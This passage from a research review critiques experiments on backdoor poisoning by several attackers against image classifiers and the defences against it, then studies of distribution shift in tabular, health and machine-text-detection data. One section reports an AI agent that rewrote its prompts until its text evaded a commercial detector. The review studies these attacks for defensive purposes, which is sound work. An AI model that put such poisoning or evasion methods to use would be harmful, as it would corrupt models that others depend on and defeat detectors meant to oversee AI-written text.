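An attacker who is losing might put the trigger on more images. Datta and co-authors started with five attackers, each with a poison rate of 20% and all with the same target label. They then let one attacker raise its rate to 40%, and finally had all five raise theirs to 90%.

| Poison rates | MNIST: first attacker | MNIST: average of the others | CIFAR-10: first attacker | CIFAR-10: average of the others |
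|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 20% | 13.3% | 10.8% | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| First at 40%, others at 20% | 98.3% | 11.7% | 53.3% | 3.7% |
| All at 90% | 2.7% | 2.8% | 7.2% | 7.7% |

When only one attacker escalated, that attacker did far better. Datta and co-authors say that the others did worse, which is true on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST their average hardly changed. When all the attackers escalated, they all failed. Datta and co-authors compare this to mutually assured destruction.

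However, the poison rate in these experiments sets the share of images that carry the trigger, how much of each image the trigger can cover and how densely it fills that area. Raising the rate from 20% to 40% doubles the number of triggered images and gives each trigger at least four times as many pixels. Either change could explain the jump on MNIST from 13.3% to 98.3%.

*Low-Loss Subspace Compression for Clean Gains against Multi-Agent Backdoor Attacks* (Datta and Shadbolt, 2022) varies poison rate and trigger size separately on CIFAR-10, and the results suggest that size matters more. With a single attacker and triggers on 10% of the pixels, raising the poison rate from 10% to 100% increased the attack's success rate from 11.5% to 36.4%. With the poison rate held at 10%, enlarging the triggers from 10% to 40% of the pixels increased it from 11.5% to 65.4%, and triggers that covered the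 whole image always succeeded.

The collapse at 90% is also evidence against dilution, since each attacker's triggered images make up 10.8% of the pool, nearly as much as the lone attacker's 12% in the first experiment. But the collapse conflicts with the later results on shared labels. With random triggers over 95% of the image and one common label, the five attackers in *Backdoors Stuck At The Frontdoor* averaged 98.4%. In the escalation test, the attackers also shared a label, with triggers almost as dense and far more triggered images, yet they averaged about 7.6% on CIFAR-10. Nothing in the two designs explains the difference. Until someone repeats the test, the claim that collective escalation destroys every attack is doubtful, at least for attackers who want the same label.

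Datta and Shadbolt also examined escalation among 100 attackers whose target labels varied. Some attackers raised their poison rate from 15% to 55%, and later from 55% to 95%. This changed how success was spread among the attackers but had little effect on their average success.

### Backdoors with adversarial and stylistic changes

Datta and Shadbolt also combined the attackers' backdoors with two other changes on CIFAR-10, so that a single image could contain up to three.

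- For an adversarial change, each attacker altered the test images with the fast gradient sign method, which makes one small change to every pixel in the direction that raises a model's loss. The attackers could not see the pooled data, so each calculated this direction on a substitute model trained only on that attacker's own images, including the triggered ones.
- For a change of style, a program repainted each attacker's images to look like a particular painting before the attacker added the trigger. Every attacker had a different style.

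Repainting did not affect the success of a lone attacker's backdoor. With 100 attackers, it lowered success further. Datta and Shadbolt had expected a consistent style to strengthen the trigger, because both would indicate the same label to the model. They conclude that attackers would do best to make their data look like everyone else's.

A stronger adversarial change made the attacker's label more likely when backdoor triggers were faint and rare, but less likely when they were dense and common. The difference comes from how well the substitute model has learned the trigger. If it has barely learned the trigger, it still classifies the image by the object shown, so the adversarial change pushes the image away from its true label and sometimes towards the attacker's. If it has learned the trigger well, it already gives the attacker's label, so the change pushes the image away from that label.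 An attacker who designed the backdoor and the adversarial change together could presumably avoid this conflict, but Datta and Shadbolt deliberately left both methods unmodified.

When an attacker only wants the model to be wrong, a dense trigger and an adversarial change do not work against each other, but combining them adds little. A dense trigger alone reduces accuracy to about 10%. An adversarial change alone also reduces it to a low level, even in a model trained on data from 100 attackers. Either change leaves little accuracy to lose, so the combined loss cannot approach the sum of the two separate losses.

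### Errors on triggered and ordinary images

Datta and Shadbolt call backfiring a natural defence and suggest that an owner who expects several attackers could concentrate on other risks. That holds if the only danger is an attacker getting a chosen answer, but not if any wrong answer is harmful. On CIFAR-10, adding attackers took away their control over which mistakes the model made but barely reduced the number of mistakes. The model classified 13.0% of triggered images correctly with one attacker and 15.5% with 100.

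Many of these errors may be due to the noise rather than the backdoor. In the grid of poison rates and trigger sizes, the weakest lone attack had a success rate of 11.5%, about the level of chance. Yet the model classified only 30.1% of those triggered images correctly, even though the triggers covered only a tenth of the pixels. A model trained on unpoisoned data might have done just as badly on the same noisy images, but the experiments don't include that comparison.

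It is unclear whether the attackers also damage the model's performance on ordinary images. In the first experiment, clean accuracy on MNIST fell from 96.1% with one attacker to 68.1% with 100. This is surprising because the attackers together always put triggers on 12% of the pool. Clean accuracy also fell unevenly. On CIFAR-10, it dropped by less than one point between two and five attackers and by more than nine points between five and ten.

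Datta and Shadbolt found no such loss on MNIST, where accuracy on their validation set was 99.7% with either one attacker or 100. On CIFAR-10, it was 84.5% with one attacker and 84.6% with 100. Only STL-10, the smallest dataset, showed a large drop, from 95.4% to 71.9%.

The reported score of 84.6% on CIFAR-10 is possible only if the validation set had far fewer triggered images than Datta and Shadbolt's description implies. They describe the set as a fifth of the pooled data, with the attackers' labels on the triggered images. With 100 attackers, 44% of the pool would be triggered images. If the model gave the attackers' labels to only 12% of them, its score could be at most 56 + 0.44 × 12, or about 61%. If the validation set was mostly clean, the figures support their statement that accuracy on ordinary images stays high.

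### Simulated attackers and one model per contributor

Datta and co-authors propose two defences for an owner who collects data from many contributors. In agent augmentation, the owner simulates extra attackers by adding random triggers to images in 60% of the clean data, in the same way as the attackers, but keeps the true labels. The model should then learn that such patterns are unrelated to the label.

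In agent indexing, the owner trains a separate model for each contributor, leaving out that contributor's data. When the contributor later sends an image to be classified, the owner uses that model, which was not trained on the contributor's trigger.

Datta and co-authors compared both with CutMix, a standard technique that pastes a piece of one training image into another. Each cell gives attack success on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy in brackets.

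| Attackers | No defence | CutMix | Simulated attackers | One model per contributor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% (92.6%) | 45.8% (84.5%) | 7.4% (78.9%) | 4.5% (87.6%) |
| 2 | 45.4% (89.4%) | 30.6% (85.2%) | 7.7% (77.4%) | 7.4% (86.5%) |
| 5 | 22.3% (88.6%) | 17.8% (82.0%) | 6.5% (78.5%) | 3.7% (89.4%) |
| 10 | 12.7% (79.2%) | 14.3% (78.9%) | 5.2% (76.2%) | 2.1% (85.3%) |
| 100 | 9.3% (74.5%) | 7.8% (72.7%) | 3.1% (71.0%) | 2.2% (82.1%) |

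Both defences nearly eliminate the attacks. Using simulated attackers lowers clean accuracy by almost 14 points when there is only one real attacker. It is also hardly worthwhile with 100 real attackers, because the attacks barely worked even without a defence.

The owner generated triggers with the same program as the attackers, so the results show that training on random pixels protects against other random pixels, but not that it would protect against a small square in the corner or a pair of sunglasses. Datta and co-authors list using only one kind of trigger as a limitation. The method also works against a lone attacker, so its success is not evidence that real attackers interfere with each other.

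Separate models lose less accuracy but require more training and more information. An owner with 100 contributors has to train 100 models, know who supplied each training image, and know who is sending each new one. If two attackers agree on a trigger and a label, leaving out one attacker's data doesn't help, because the other's data teaches the model the same backdoor. A single attacker who registers under two names could do the same. Datta and co-authors recommend the method only where the number of parties is known in advance and joining is difficult.

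With 100 attackers, the separate models have a clean accuracy of 82.1%, compared with 74.5% for the model trained on everything. This gap is hard to explain, because each separate model's training set leaves out only 0.6% of the pool and still includes the other 99 attackers' images. Accuracy may vary by several points between training runs, in which case the decline in clean accuracy in the undefended models is also less certain than it looks.

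### Averaging the models

Defences that stop the attacker's label from appearing may still leave the model with the wrong answer. The third paper, on low-loss subspaces, therefore sets a different goal, which is to classify triggered images correctly. Datta and Shadbolt adapt the approach that they used for task shift. With N attackers, the procedure is:

1. Start N networks from identical weights.
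2. Train each network on all the data except one attacker's, with a small penalty if its weights differ from those of the other networks.
3. Classify new images with the average of the N sets of weights, or combine the answers from 1,000 random mixtures of them.

The owner still needs to know who contributed each training image but no longer needs to know who sends the test images. Datta and Shadbolt tested a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with triggers on 40% of the pixels. The table gives attack success, then the share of triggered images the model classified correctly.

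| Defence | 2 attackers | 5 attackers | 10 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% / 12.5% | 28.5% / 13.5% | 21.0% / 11.5% |
| Simulated attackers | 6.0% / 24.5% | 7.5% / 36.5% | 10.0% / 34.9% |
| Activation clustering | 10.7% / 43.0% | 9.4% / 45.0% | 9.1% / 44.8% |
| One model per contributor | 5.5% / 32.0% | 9.0% / 49.5% | 10.4% / 55.8% |
| Mixed weights | 5.1% / 48.5% | 3.4% / 55.0% | 10.1% / 62.9% |

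Activation clustering, an older defence, groups the training images by the activity they cause inside the network and removes groups that look suspicious.

Mixing the weights gave the most correct answers in each column, and its advantage over the separate models was largest with two attackers. Mixing also worked better with more attackers, probably because leaving one out removes 45% of the data when there are two but only 9% when there are ten.

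Accuracy with ten attackers depended on how the networks were trained. It fell from 62.9% to 14.9% when the networks started from different random weights, and was 14.7% when Datta and Shadbolt rewarded differences between the weights instead of penalising them. When they trained each network on only one attacker's data, accuracy was 45.8%, possibly because each network then learned that attacker's backdoor.

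The main drawback is computing time. Datta and Shadbolt trained the networks for 5,000 passes through the data, compared with about 30 for an ordinary model. The final model need not be larger, though, because the average of the weights did about as well as the 1,000 mixtures. Some individual mixtures were at least 10% more accurate, but Datta and Shadbolt don't yet have a way to find them without the correct labels.

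Datta and Shadbolt report a validation accuracy of 92–93% for the small network, which would be remarkably high on CIFAR-10 for a network with only 15,722 weights. They give the same range for ResNet-18 in their earlier paper, so they may have carried it over by mistake. Without the small network's real accuracy on ordinary images, it is unclear how much of the damage the defence repairs.

The other problem is in a comparison of trigger sizes. Datta and Shadbolt report that mixed weights classified 46.1% of triggered images correctly when the trigger covered every pixel. By their formula, such a trigger replaces the entire picture, so all of an attacker's test images would be identical, and no classifier could get more than about 10% of them right in a balanced set of ten classes. Their grid for undefended models shows almost exactly 10% in this case. The test must have differed from its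 description, and the same may be true of the other trigger sizes in that comparison.

### Several triggers that work together

All three papers use small image classifiers and triggers made of random pixels, so the interference they report may not occur with other triggers or with language models. There is also evidence that one model can hold several working triggers. Datta and Shadbolt describe two attacks by Xue and colleagues (2020), who used several patterns in one model and achieved high success rates. In one attack the patterns were different intensities of a single trigger, and in the other the backdoor responded only when several partial patterns appeared together. Li and colleagues (2024), who study training sets with several triggers, also find that triggers can coexist.

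The attacks by Xue and colleagues are consistent with the experiments on interference. One attacker controlled all the patterns and could choose ones that were compatible, much like the five attackers who agreed on a label. Datta and Shadbolt attribute the success of those five to a region that their dense triggers shared, and they expect that the patterns used by Xue and colleagues also share one. The number of triggers is therefore a poor predictor of whether they will fail.

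The same distinction applies to federated learning, in which participants train on their own data and send only updates to a shared model. According to Datta and Shadbolt, earlier attacks on such systems mostly involve one attacker who controls several participants. Xie and colleagues (2020), for example, split a trigger into small patterns and had a different participant insert each one. These participants are not rivals, so there is no reason to expect their attacks to backfire.

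Datta and Shadbolt propose extending their work to rival attackers in federated learning, but they do not test this. In that setting, participants' honest data would also differ, as images from different hospitals do. The closest experiment is the one with repainted images, in which 100 attackers with different styles did worse than 100 attackers with ordinary photographs. But the owner in that experiment trained on everyone's images in one pool. In federated learning the owner sees only the updates and therefore could not use any defence that requires leaving out or relabelling particular images.

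## Shifts observed in field data

In the backdoor experiments, the researchers chose the number of attackers and what each one did. A hospital or a company that runs a text detector has no such control over changes in its data, and may notice them only when the model starts making mistakes.

### Fifteen tasks from public records

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) presents the broadest collection of tabular field data. Each of its 15 tasks is to predict the answer to a yes-or-no question about a person or an institution, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or whether a patient has diabetes. The data cover health care, finance, education, public policy and voting. For each task, Gardner and colleagues divided the records by a variable such as school, region or type of insurance, then trained models on some groups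 and tested them on others.

Ordinary models lost between 1.3 and 34.5 percentage points of accuracy. These losses aren't typical of shifts in the field, because the benchmark includes only tasks with a significant loss. Where there was no obvious way to divide the records, Gardner and colleagues tried each group as the target and kept the one with the largest loss. The benchmark therefore can't show how often a change of setting harms a model.

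For each task, they estimated three changes:

- For P(y), they squared the difference between the shares of "yes" labels in the two sets.
- For P(x), they used an optimal-transport distance between the two sets.
- For P(y|x), they trained a network on the training domain and compared its internal activity on the two sets.

Only the change in P(y) tracked the loss of accuracy, with a correlation of about 0.7. Gardner and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. The other two measures have serious problems. The measure for P(y|x) depends only on the inputs and uses no target labels, so the study provides very little evidence about concept shift.

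Scale is also a problem, because the distance for P(x) ranges from 1.3 for the task on lead in children's blood to 64 billion for deaths in intensive care, so one or two tasks can dominate a correlation. Ranking the tasks limits their influence. The rank correlation with the loss is 0.67 for the change in label shares, 0.19 for the distance between features and 0.01 for the network's activity. This supports the original finding, though ranking doesn't make the units comparable between tasks.

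Gardner and colleagues also report that training-domain accuracy and the change in label shares together explain over 99% of the variance in target accuracy, which is probably too high. For LightGBM, one of the ordinary models, a standard regression on the published figures explains 82% of the variance. A regression forced through the origin gives 99.3%, but that figure is not the share of variance explained in the usual sense.

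### Evidence that one shift was not enough

Gardner and colleagues write that almost all real shifts mix changes in P(x), P(y) and P(y|x) in unknown proportions. At least one of their tasks must involve more than label shift. That task uses data from ASSISTments, a tutoring program, to predict whether a student will answer the next problem correctly. LightGBM mispredicted 6.4% of answers at schools in the training data and 40.9% at other schools.

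Wrong answers made up 30.5% of the data at the training schools and 56.3% at the others. Under pure label shift, the worst case is that all of LightGBM's errors were on students who answered wrongly. Its error would then have risen from 6.4% to 6.4 × 56.3/30.5, or 11.8%. The other 29 points of error must come from a change in the distribution of features within each label.

This calculation shows that two components changed, but not why. Schools differ in their teachers, pupils and use of the program, and no two schools in the data differ in only one of these. The data also contain no measurement of the second change alone, so the interaction between the two changes is unknown.

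### Robust training compared with ordinary training

Methods designed for shifted data did no better than ordinary ones. Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods, tuning each over 100 trials. CatBoost, an ordinary method that combines many decision trees, averaged 99.4% of the best target accuracy on each task. Group DRO, which trains a network to do well on its worst group, averaged 96.2%, about the same as two other ordinary tree methods. Risk extrapolation came last at 87.6%, although Ibrahim and colleagues had found that the same kind of penalty helped against image attacks. Robust methods narrowed the gap between training and target accuracy, but mostly by lowering training accuracy.

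Specialised methods also helped little in the controlled image experiments by Jeon and colleagues at EPFL. Methods meant for label shift did badly too. On the public health insurance task, the accuracy of one fell from 77.6% to 36.4%, the same accuracy as a model that predicts that nobody is covered.

The test was hard for these methods because they received no target data, not even unlabelled records. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk's method, which did well on intensive-care patients, received unlabelled target records and was tested on a shift made to fit its assumption.

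### Seven health tasks

Seven of the TableShift tasks concern health, and they show one reason label shares track the loss so closely. The next table compares LightGBM with a rule that always predicts "no".

| Prediction | Groups differ by | Share of "yes", training → target | LightGBM accuracy, training → target | Always "no", training → target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High blood lead in children | Poverty level | 2.9% → 8.0% | 97.1% → 92.0% | 97.1% → 92.0% |
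| Sepsis within six hours | Length of stay | 1.2% → 7.5% | 98.8% → 92.8% | 98.8% → 92.5% |
| Diabetes | Race | 12.7% → 17.4% | 87.6% → 83.3% | 87.3% → 82.6% |
| Death in hospital after intensive care | Insurance | 8.5% → 12.4% | 94.6% → 88.3% | 91.5% → 87.6% |
| Long stay in intensive care | Insurance | 39.8% → 45.6% | 68.9% → 65.5% | 60.2% → 54.4% |
| Readmission within 30 days | Admission source | 41.6% → 49.4% | 65.8% → 59.8% | 58.4% → 50.6% |
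| High blood pressure | Body mass index | 40.2% → 58.4% | 67.8% → 63.4% | 59.8% → 41.6% |

In the first three rows, LightGBM was barely more accurate than always answering "no". A model that always answers "no" loses one percentage point of accuracy for each percentage point by which the condition becomes more common, whatever happens to the patients' other features, so most of the loss in these rows comes from the condition becoming more common. To find out whether these models still recognise sick patients, a hospital would have to count the ones they miss.

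Predicting deaths depends more on the features. LightGBM's error was 5.4% on the training group and could have risen to at most 7.9% under pure label shift. It rose to 11.7%, so the distribution of features within each label probably changed as well. However, the test set from the training group had only 890 patients, and CatBoost's error exceeded the limit by only about one percentage point. Insurance is also correlated with age and income in the United States, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

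### How common joint shifts are in health care

*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim about how often joint shifts occur, calling them "more common than not in healthcare", but gives no count. Its framework sorts shifts by cause into changes in the patients, changes in how hospitals select, treat and record them, and changes in what the medical terms mean.

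Examples from medicine show that each of these shifts happens. Doctors redefined sepsis in 2016, making organ failure the main criterion instead of inflammation. Some clinics measure patients' weight and height, while others rely on what patients report. COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, so hospitals recorded early cases as pneumonia or respiratory distress. The patients and the meaning of these recorded diagnoses probably changed together. But these examples don't measure how prevalence, scanners and coding changed at the same hospital, or how much harm each change did.

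How common joint shifts are also depends on what one counts. Suppose half of the pneumonia clinic's patients are over 60, and 30% of these older patients are sick, compared with 10% of younger patients. The mark appears on 80% of sick patients' images in both age groups, but on 19% of well older patients' images and 3% of well younger patients' images. These figures reproduce the clinic's original table.

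If the share of patients over 60 rises to 80% and nothing else changes, the share of sick patients rises from 20% to 26%. The mark appears on 15% of well patients' images instead of 10%, and the rule's error rises from 12% to 16.4%. The chance that a marked patient is sick falls from 67% to 65%. This single change in age alters P(y), P(x), P(x|y) and P(y|x). Butler and colleagues call this a confounder shift and classify it as a joint shift.

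If a shift counts as joint whenever several components change, almost any change in the mix of patients qualifies, and the claim is very likely true. If a joint shift must have several causes, testing the claim would require records of when each hospital changed its equipment, codes and admissions.

The remedy depends on the cause of the shift. Butler and colleagues describe an invented hospital where a sepsis model fails because the monitors differ from those that recorded its training data. Reweighting the training patients doesn't help, since the hospital's monitors give different readings for the same patient, so the hospital has to calibrate them.

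### New topics and new generators

RAID tested detectors of machine-written text on a grid of topics, generators and attacks, but most newer studies change one factor at a time. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It fine-tuned RoBERTa to tell human, machine and mixed texts apart, and compared it with published results for two specialised detectors. The last column gives the joint loss minus the sum of the two separate losses.

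| Detector | Familiar texts | New topic | New generator | Both new | Difference from sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-DetectAIve | 94.3% | 52.8% | 75.7% | 62.9% | −28.7 points |
| FAID | 95.6% | 62.8% | 93.3% | 66.6% | −6.1 points |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 93.7% | 72.7% | 92.7% | 67.7% | +4.0 points |

The results are inconclusive about whether the shifts compound. With both shifts, RoBERTa lost more than the sum of its losses from each shift alone, and the excess was about twice the standard deviation estimated from its repeated runs. The other two lost less than the sum. They did better with both shifts than with a new topic alone, perhaps because the texts in the two test sets were not equally hard. After some extra training on examples from the new settings, RoBERTa reached 91.5% on new topics and 88.2% with both shifts.

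Moving a detector to another benchmark can change topics and generators together, and the detection rate sometimes fell almost to zero. One detector caught 78.4% of machine texts on its own benchmark, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts. On another benchmark it caught 4.2%, though it still scored a random machine text above a random human text 92% of the time. A few human texts with very high scores can cause this by forcing the threshold up. In a separate test that changed only the topic, Shen and colleagues found that the detector confidently labelled most human texts on unfamiliar topics as machine-written.

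### Several languages

*DetectRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 3.46 million texts in eight languages, from six domains and four generators. Half of the comparison used two labels, human and machine. The other half added a third label for human text that a language model had polished, expanded or condensed. The table gives F1 scores for a network called mDeBERTa. F1 combines the share of each class that a detector finds with the share of its answers for that class that are right.

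| Test texts | Two labels | Three labels |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 99.96 | 96.81 |
| New domain | 96.04 | 79.17 |
| New generator | 99.33 | 92.07 |
| New language | 97.63 | 76.26 |
| Paraphrased | 73.43 | 85.25 |
| Small changes to characters | 98.26 | 97.22 |

With a third label, switching to a new language lowered performance by over 20 points instead of about two. Changes that seem harmless may therefore lower performance considerably once people use language models to edit their own writing. But each row of the table covers only one named change, so the table doesn't show performance on paraphrased text in a new language.

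On DetectRL-X, new domains did more harm than new generators, as they did in Shen and colleagues' tests. On RAID, new generators did more harm to a detector trained only on GPT-2 text. This difference may be because the generators in DetectRL-X are much closer to one another in age and ability than GPT-2 is to GPT-4. Which shift does more harm depends on the generators the detector was trained on.

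Naming the model that wrote a text is a harder task. In *MultiGhostBench*, Greco, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had five language models write 928 books in six languages, averaging about 59,000 words each. They left one model's books at a time out of the detector's training data and expected the detector to reject those books instead of attributing them to another model. This is a task shift, because the correct answer is no longer among the known authors. It usually reduced the detector's performance more than a change of genre did.

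More training data didn't always help with unseen authors. A multilingual version of RoBERTa did worse on them in Italian, Chinese and English when it had 10 to 30 training books per model than when it had one to five. Greco and colleagues suggest that it became too confident in the authors it was trained on. They deliberately avoided changing language and genre at the same time, which makes the effect of language clearer but leaves the combined effect unmeasured.

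*Increasing the Robustness of the Fine-tuned Multilingual Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2025) reports that training detectors on a mixture of languages, domains, generators and disguised texts lowers accuracy slightly on familiar data and raises it significantly on unfamiliar data. Results from the shared task on RAID support the same conclusion. Neither finding helps much in detecting text from a generator released after training.

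### Detectors that adapt after release

In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) studied detectors that keep learning from the texts they receive. They had 11 language models rewrite scientific abstracts from 2010 to 2025. They tested the detectors first against deliberate evasion, then against new language models, and then against gradual change in human writing.

The main method starts with texts known to be human and a batch of new, unlabelled texts. It trains a classifier to mark all the known texts as human, but as few of the new texts as possible. If human writing has not changed and a classifier can separate it from machine writing, the ideal classifier identifies the machine texts without any labels for them.

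In the first test, an AI agent rewrote its instructions to a language model until the resulting texts passed a detector. This lowered the share of machine-written abstracts caught by Pangram, a commercial detector, from 96% to 27%. After three rounds against Ren and colleagues' own detectors, their adapting detector caught 99% of machine-written sentences, while an ordinary detector, retrained between rounds, caught 49.2%. But the adapting detector's balanced accuracy was 94.4%, so it must have wrongly flagged about 10% of human sentences. Judging by its figures, Pangram flagged almost no human abstracts. A school might prefer a detector that misses more machine text but wrongly flags less human writing.

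In the second test, Pangram flagged only 34% of the abstracts written by GPT 5.4 as machine-written or machine-assisted when the model was released in March 2026. Pangram had been nearly perfect on older models, and improved greatly on GPT 5.4 after an update in May. Its developers had reported a detection rate of 99.5% on GPT 5.4 in their own test. Ren and colleagues suggest that text length, or their own unusual prompt and data, might explain the difference.

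If both figures are right, the shifts may have compounded in the field. The detector worked well on the abstracts and prompt with older models, and on the new model in the company's test, but failed on the combination. However, the two organisations used different texts, and a factorial test with one set of documents would be much better evidence.

In the third test, Ren and colleagues trained detectors on writing from 2010 and tested them on later writing from before language models were in wide use. An ordinary detector recognised 85.9% of human sentences from 2010 as human, but only 73.4% of those from 2020. One widely used method estimated that machines had written 15.1% of the sentences in abstracts from 2020, when the true figure was presumably close to zero. The adapting detector's recognition rate stayed near 90%, but for this test it treated machine writing as fixed and looked for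 changes in human writing.

Each version therefore works only if either human or machine text stays the same. If both change, the first version can't distinguish new human phrases from new machine phrases, because neither occurs in the old human texts. Both do change in the field, as companies release new models and people's writing shifts, partly through reading what the models produce. Ren and colleagues tested the shifts separately and mostly simulated them, so their results don't show how well adaptation works when both happen together.

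The number of evaders is also unknown. The method works because machine texts in a batch resemble one another, and each round of the evasion test used one set of rewriting instructions. A public detector might receive texts from thousands of people with different tools, which would probably make adaptation harder, or from one service with thousands of customers. Its logs don't distinguish these cases. An adapting detector also trains on the texts it receives, so evaders could try to influence what it learns. We can't tell from the field data whether several evaders would interfere with one another, as the backdoor attackers did.
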